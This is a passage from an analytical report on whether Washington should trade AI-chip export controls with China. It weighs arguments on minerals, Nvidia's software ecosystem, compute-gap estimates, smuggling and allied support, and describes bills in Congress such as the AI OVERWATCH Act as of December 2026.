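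The rule may still give Washington something to trade later. Before November, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad without American permission, so Washington could not offer that access as a concession. Now BIS decides on each large rental, and it could approve more of them, without changing the regulation, if China released magnets faster or bought more soybeans. Officials said they had used the H20 restriction in much the same way in 2025. There is no sign that officials wrote the new rule for that purpose, and the long campaign in Congress suggests they did not.

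Rented access is also easier to take away than a chip. BIS can tell an operator in Malaysia to stop serving ByteDance or lose its future supply of chips, which it needs to stay in business. Letting China rent chips therefore gives Washington more lasting leverage than letting it buy them, as long as BIS can find out who is using the machines.

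## Arguments for and against trading export controls

When Washington restricted rented computing power in November 2026, it gained another concession it could offer China in a negotiation. The government is divided over whether to make such offers at all. For years both parties agreed that keeping advanced chips from China was essential to America's technological lead. Khawam (2026) says in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the Trump administration has upended this consensus. Administration officials have defended trading the controls mostly in short remarks to interviewers, and have not always agreed with one another. Their critics in Congress have written letters and, more recently, bills.

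### Controls as a tool of foreign policy

Governments often bargain over security. In arms-control treaties, each side gives up weapons it would rather keep. In the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States and its partners lifted sanctions in return for limits on uranium enrichment. Congress listed foreign policy among the purposes of export controls. A control that Washington will never ease can hold China back, but it gives Beijing no reason to change its behaviour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had this kind of exchange in mind in July 2025 when he said each side had things the other wanted.

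However, the treaties exchanged security for security. Limits on enrichment reduced the danger that had led to the sanctions, whereas a Chinese order for soybeans does not change what Chinese engineers can do with an H200. Representatives Gregory Meeks and Raja Krishnamoorthi made this objection in their July 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, writing that using the controls as leverage in commercial talks "undermines their core purpose" (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Committee Ranking Member Meeks and Krishnamoorthi to Trump Administration*, 2025). In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress that the bureau's mission was to safeguard "the crown jewels of the American economy". That description suits the critics because it is at odds with the government's willingness to trade what the bureau protects.

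The objection is convincing when chips are traded for farm goods but weaker when they are traded for minerals, because weapons makers also need rare-earth magnets. But the 2025 truce left in place China's ban on dual-use exports to the US military, so civilian industry got most of the benefit.

### China's hold on minerals

The United States may have to ease some chip controls in exchange for rare earths. When China delayed rare-earth licences in the spring of 2025, some American manufacturers began shutting down. The danger from a Chinese laboratory with more chips would develop more slowly and is less certain. Until the United States secures other supplies, refusing every such trade would mean accepting factory closures or finding another way to get China to approve exports.

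The United States' need for Chinese minerals is a reason to offer China something, but not necessarily chips. At Busan, the United States cut tariffs and won a pause in China's mineral export controls without offering Blackwell chips. Tariff cuts are also easier to undo than chip sales, because the United States could not recover chips once they were delivered.

Washington would face a harder choice if Beijing insisted on chips, because it would have to weigh lost production against Chinese computing power. In a Fortune report, *Nvidia and AMD's 'special treatment' from Trump*, Gordon (2025) suggested that Chinese officials might demand a rollback of chip controls as part of a grand bargain. The United States has not publicly faced that choice, and in 2026 Beijing was mostly keeping licensed chips out.

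### Keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software

Developers write AI software for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform. Moving a large project to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting parts of it. As long as Chinese engineers work in CUDA, Huawei has fewer customers for its chips and fewer outside programmers to improve its software. Revenue from China also helps Nvidia fund research on its next chips.

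The first principle in Huang's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He also argues that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Lutnick used the same reasoning when he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted". Supporters of the H20 deal pointed to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei took the lead despite American curbs, according to International Intrigue's *Trump demands 15% of Nvidia’s China revenue*.

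However, the plan depends on Beijing's cooperation. Beijing can keep customers for Huawei by favouring domestic processors for inference, as it did in July 2026, while Chinese companies still get the American chips they need most.

The benefit to research is also doubtful. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so its research plans can hardly depend on sales there. When factory capacity is short, selling a chip to China may mean selling one fewer to an American company, which adds little to Nvidia's income. Critics of the H20 deal, including Matt Pottinger, who shaped China policy in Trump's first term, also argued that more chips for China would mean fewer for the United States. Huang recognises this competition for supply in his second principle, that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country.

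Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both Huang and Amodei have a commercial interest, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

Even if Huang is right, his argument supports selling chips rather than using access to them as a bargaining chip. If the sales strengthen the United States, Washington should allow them regardless of what Beijing offers, and it forgoes some of that benefit each time it delays them to seek a better deal.

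### Do older chips give up little?

Lutnick wanted the United States to stay one step ahead of what China could build, and Bessent described the H20 as several levels below Nvidia's best. On this view, a chip loses much of its strategic value once its successor arrives, so Washington gives up little by licensing the older model and holding back the new one. China still values the older chip because it cannot make enough of its own.

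Buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them. Khan and colleagues estimated that a training cluster of H200s would cost 50% extra, which a large company might well pay. Critics such as Pottinger called the H20 world-class at inference and saw no real divide between chips that improve a company's emojis and chips that improve weapons.

Bessent's description is fair for a single chip, but the number of chips matters more. The United States would give up little by letting China buy 10,000 older chips, but a good deal by letting it buy two million.

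### How H200 sales would change the compute gap

Khan and colleagues compared the AI computing power that each country would gain from chips produced in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, they expected the United States to gain between 21 and 49 times as much as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

The ranges are wide because the result depends on how developers use the chips and how many China buys. Blackwell's lead over the H200 is greatest with 4-bit numbers, so the larger advantages depend on developers using 4-bit arithmetic. The lowest figure, near parity, applies if China buys many chips and developers make little use of 4-bit arithmetic.

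Both governments still limited sales in 2026. Nvidia's deliveries in the quarter that ended in October came to perhaps 3–4% of the two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by January. The near-parity scenario therefore shows what could happen if both governments removed their limits. The comparison also covers only one year's chips. The United States already had a large stock, so its total lead would shrink more slowly than its lead in new chips.

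McGuire compared manufacturers rather than countries, and forecast that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The effects shown below are a rough estimate based on that forecast, and McGuire did not calculate them himself. If Nvidia's output is 100 units, Huawei's is 4, and each unit Nvidia sells to China is one fewer for its other customers.

| Share of Nvidia's output sold to China | China's supply | Left for Nvidia's other customers | Ratio |
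|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100 | 25 to 1 |
| 4% | 8 | 96 | 12 to 1 |
| 10% | 14 | 90 | about 6 to 1 |
| 20% | 24 | 80 | about 3 to 1 |

China's supply of AI chips is so small that buying 4% of Nvidia's output would double it, but even buying 20% would leave China well behind the United States. The estimate is crude because it leaves out other chipmakers, smuggling and rented chips, and because not all of Nvidia's other customers are American. Imports would also matter less if Huawei makes more chips than McGuire expected.

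Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate that restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into China draw 1.5 gigawatts. They did not model H200 sales, but the H200s that BIS had approved by May would draw only a little over a quarter of that. Power is an imperfect measure of computing, since newer chips do more work per watt, and any estimate of hidden goods is uncertain. It is also unclear whether the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and the rest of the servers, which the H200 figure leaves out. If the estimate is roughly right, a comparison that assumes no smuggling overstates how much difference licensed sales make. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad reduce that difference further.

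Large H200 sales would narrow the gap considerably, but actual sales were too small to do so. National totals are also a poor guide to what any one developer can do, because a company could train a leading model with a fraction of the country's chips if it had enough of them in one place.

### Chips last longer than promises

If the United States trades chips for future Chinese purchases, it gives up its side of the bargain first. Even if Washington could recover the chips from Chinese data centres, China would keep any models trained on them. The purchases depend on decisions that Beijing makes every season, and by September 2026 it was already behind on the farm purchases it had promised in May.

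Washington could correct much of this imbalance by delivering in stages. For example, it could divide a licence for 75,000 chips into four lots of 18,750 and release each one after China had completed a quarter's purchases. Chips also go out of date, so a buyer that wants to keep up has to keep buying.

Delivering chips in stages is a good approach for future deals, but it protects the United States only while China wants the next shipment. It also doesn't stop China from learning from the chips it has already received.

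### What allies and rivals learn

The United States cannot enforce its chip controls alone. China needs chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. A Dutch minister who asks ASML to give up some of that revenue has to argue that the sales are dangerous, which is harder if Washington trades away its own controls.

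Mario Morales of the market research firm IDC told Gordon that the H20 revenue deal suggested national security was "not really the issue". He expected some companies and countries to stop following American policy. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, said that governments often dislike telling their companies to forgo sales, so they may refuse to join the controls or barely enforce them. Gordon suggested that Japan and South Korea might bring up the controls in their own trade talks with Trump. Rivals could also conclude that the controls are negotiable. Meeks and Krishnamoorthi warned of "a dangerous signal that critical guardrails are up for negotiation".

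The best reply is that allied support for export controls was already weak before the controls were traded. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said Japanese and Dutch officials had resisted serious alignment under President Biden and that allies would be glad to see Washington step back. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, expected all parties to hesitate to disrupt a complex coalition because they could not predict the results.

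Triolo's evidence partly supports the critics, since reluctant governments are the most likely to use an American exception as an excuse to loosen their own controls. But in August 2025 Morales and Gordon were predicting what allies might do, and they did not report that any ally had loosened its controls. The harm so far is easier to see in Washington's continued need to ask allies for help. In February 2026, Meeks and his committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, led a letter calling for closer cooperation with allies on chipmaking tools, according to Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (2026). They sent it to the Secretary of State and to Lutnick, who had been defending chip sales to China.

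### Does bargaining invite more pressure?

China won relief by restricting minerals in the autumn of 2025, which gives it a reason to restrict them again. It suspended its controls rather than repealing them, so it can still threaten to reimpose them.

China's threat to restrict minerals can also work without Beijing carrying it out. In February 2026, Meeks and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick who had ordered the administration's reported suspension of several security measures against China, and whether anyone had assessed the risk (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Kamlager-Dove Demand Secretary Lutnick Provide Answers*, 2026). By July, lawmakers were frustrated that the Entity List had stalled, Legis1 reported from a hearing with Kessler. If officials held back new controls because they feared losing access to minerals, China gained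 a concession without negotiating for it.

China could still restrict mineral exports if the United States refused to bargain. It imposed both its 2024 gallium ban and its April 2025 rare-earth controls in retaliation for American measures. It may have hoped for relief in both cases, but it also had reason to punish Washington and discourage further measures. The United States can use export controls in the same way, as its officials said they had done with the H20. A bargain can then keep the two governments from endlessly adding restrictions.

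The critics are right that rewarding pressure encourages more of it, but a country can safely refuse to trade only if it can withstand the pressure. New mineral supplies would therefore protect American chip controls better than a promise never to negotiate over them.

### How Congress would limit the President

Congress first tried to restrict chip sales through the annual defence policy bill in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to countries under a US arms embargo. Caputo and Curi reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, led the effort to keep the act out of the bill. Negotiators left it out, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. BIS later built a similar condition into its H200 rule.

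Lawmakers then wrote several other bills. The first three in the table were close to becoming law in December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; let Congress review other advanced chip licences; restrict remote access to chips abroad | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
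| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of foreign chipmaking equipment; give partner countries 150 days to align their controls | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Secure and Feasible Exports Act | Halt licences for at least 30 months for chips better than those already approved | Separate bill, introduced in December 2025 |
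| Meeks's bill | Block sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200 | Separate bill, introduced in December 2025 |
| H.R. 8284 | Enforce a presumption of denial for sensitive technology | Separate bill, before a House committee in April 2026 |

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the terms and position of the first three. The others come from *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China* (Roy, 2025), and *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, 2026).

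The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit the President most directly. Mast introduced it in the House after Trump approved the H200, arguing that Congress should oversee these chips as it oversees arms sales, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025). The House and Senate versions differ in detail, but the review would work roughly as follows:

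1. Before approving a licence for an advanced chip, the Commerce Department makes certain certifications and notifies Congress, as FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement of the Senate version, explains.
2. The House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees have 30 days to examine it, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026).
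3. Congress can stop the licence by passing a joint resolution, ArcaMax reports.
4. The President can veto the resolution. Congress then needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override the veto.

The last step weakens the review, because a President who wanted the sale would probably use the veto. In 2019 Congress passed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

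The review would still prevent a President from promising Beijing immediate delivery of chips at a summit, and lawmakers would learn of a sale before the chips shipped. In 2026 the public saw the full list of approved H200 buyers only when Mast released BIS's files, months after the approvals.

The ban on Blackwell is a firmer limit because it needs no further vote. The version that a House committee approved in January would have lasted at least two years, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia’s China win* (2026). If the 18-month version became law and took effect at the end of December 2026, it would expire in late June 2028, when Trump would have about seven months left in office, compared with less than one month after a two-year ban.

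Sacks objected to the bill in January by sharing a post that claimed it "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China" and adding "Correct" (Roll Call, 2026). He had a point, since the President cannot offer China chips that the law forbids selling to it. Beijing might make much larger concessions for Blackwell chips than for the H200s it kept out.

A legal ban can also help a negotiator. A President who cannot license Blackwell chips can refuse a Chinese request without seeming unfriendly, and Beijing gains less by pressing for the chips. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor of the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, presents it as support for the administration. His office's statement, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), describes it as codifying Trump's own restrictions. Trump could change his policy in a day, but he would need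 Congress to change the law.

The Chip Security Act would make smuggling easier to detect, and so make licences more valuable. Nvidia took a similar step in late November, when it announced that companies renting out its chips abroad would have to adopt its tracking software. The MATCH Act sets a deadline for reluctant allies instead of trying to persuade them. An earlier draft would have banned ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission. In July, Beijing denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

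The three bills would prevent a President from offering China Nvidia's best chips for a time, but would leave most other concessions available. Under any of them, a President could still cut tariffs or suspend a rule like the one on subsidiaries. H200 sales could also continue unless Congress voted to block them.

By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the three chip measures to the bill. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reports that Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, calls his support only "a significant endorsement".

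Scott announced his support shortly before his committee questioned Huang. "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut," he said at the hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, supports all three bills. Outside Congress, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, had urged lawmakers not to harm the AI chip industry.

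On 4 December the negotiators had not yet published the final text of the defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass it and send it to Trump, who could reject the chip measures only by vetoing the whole bill. He had vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.
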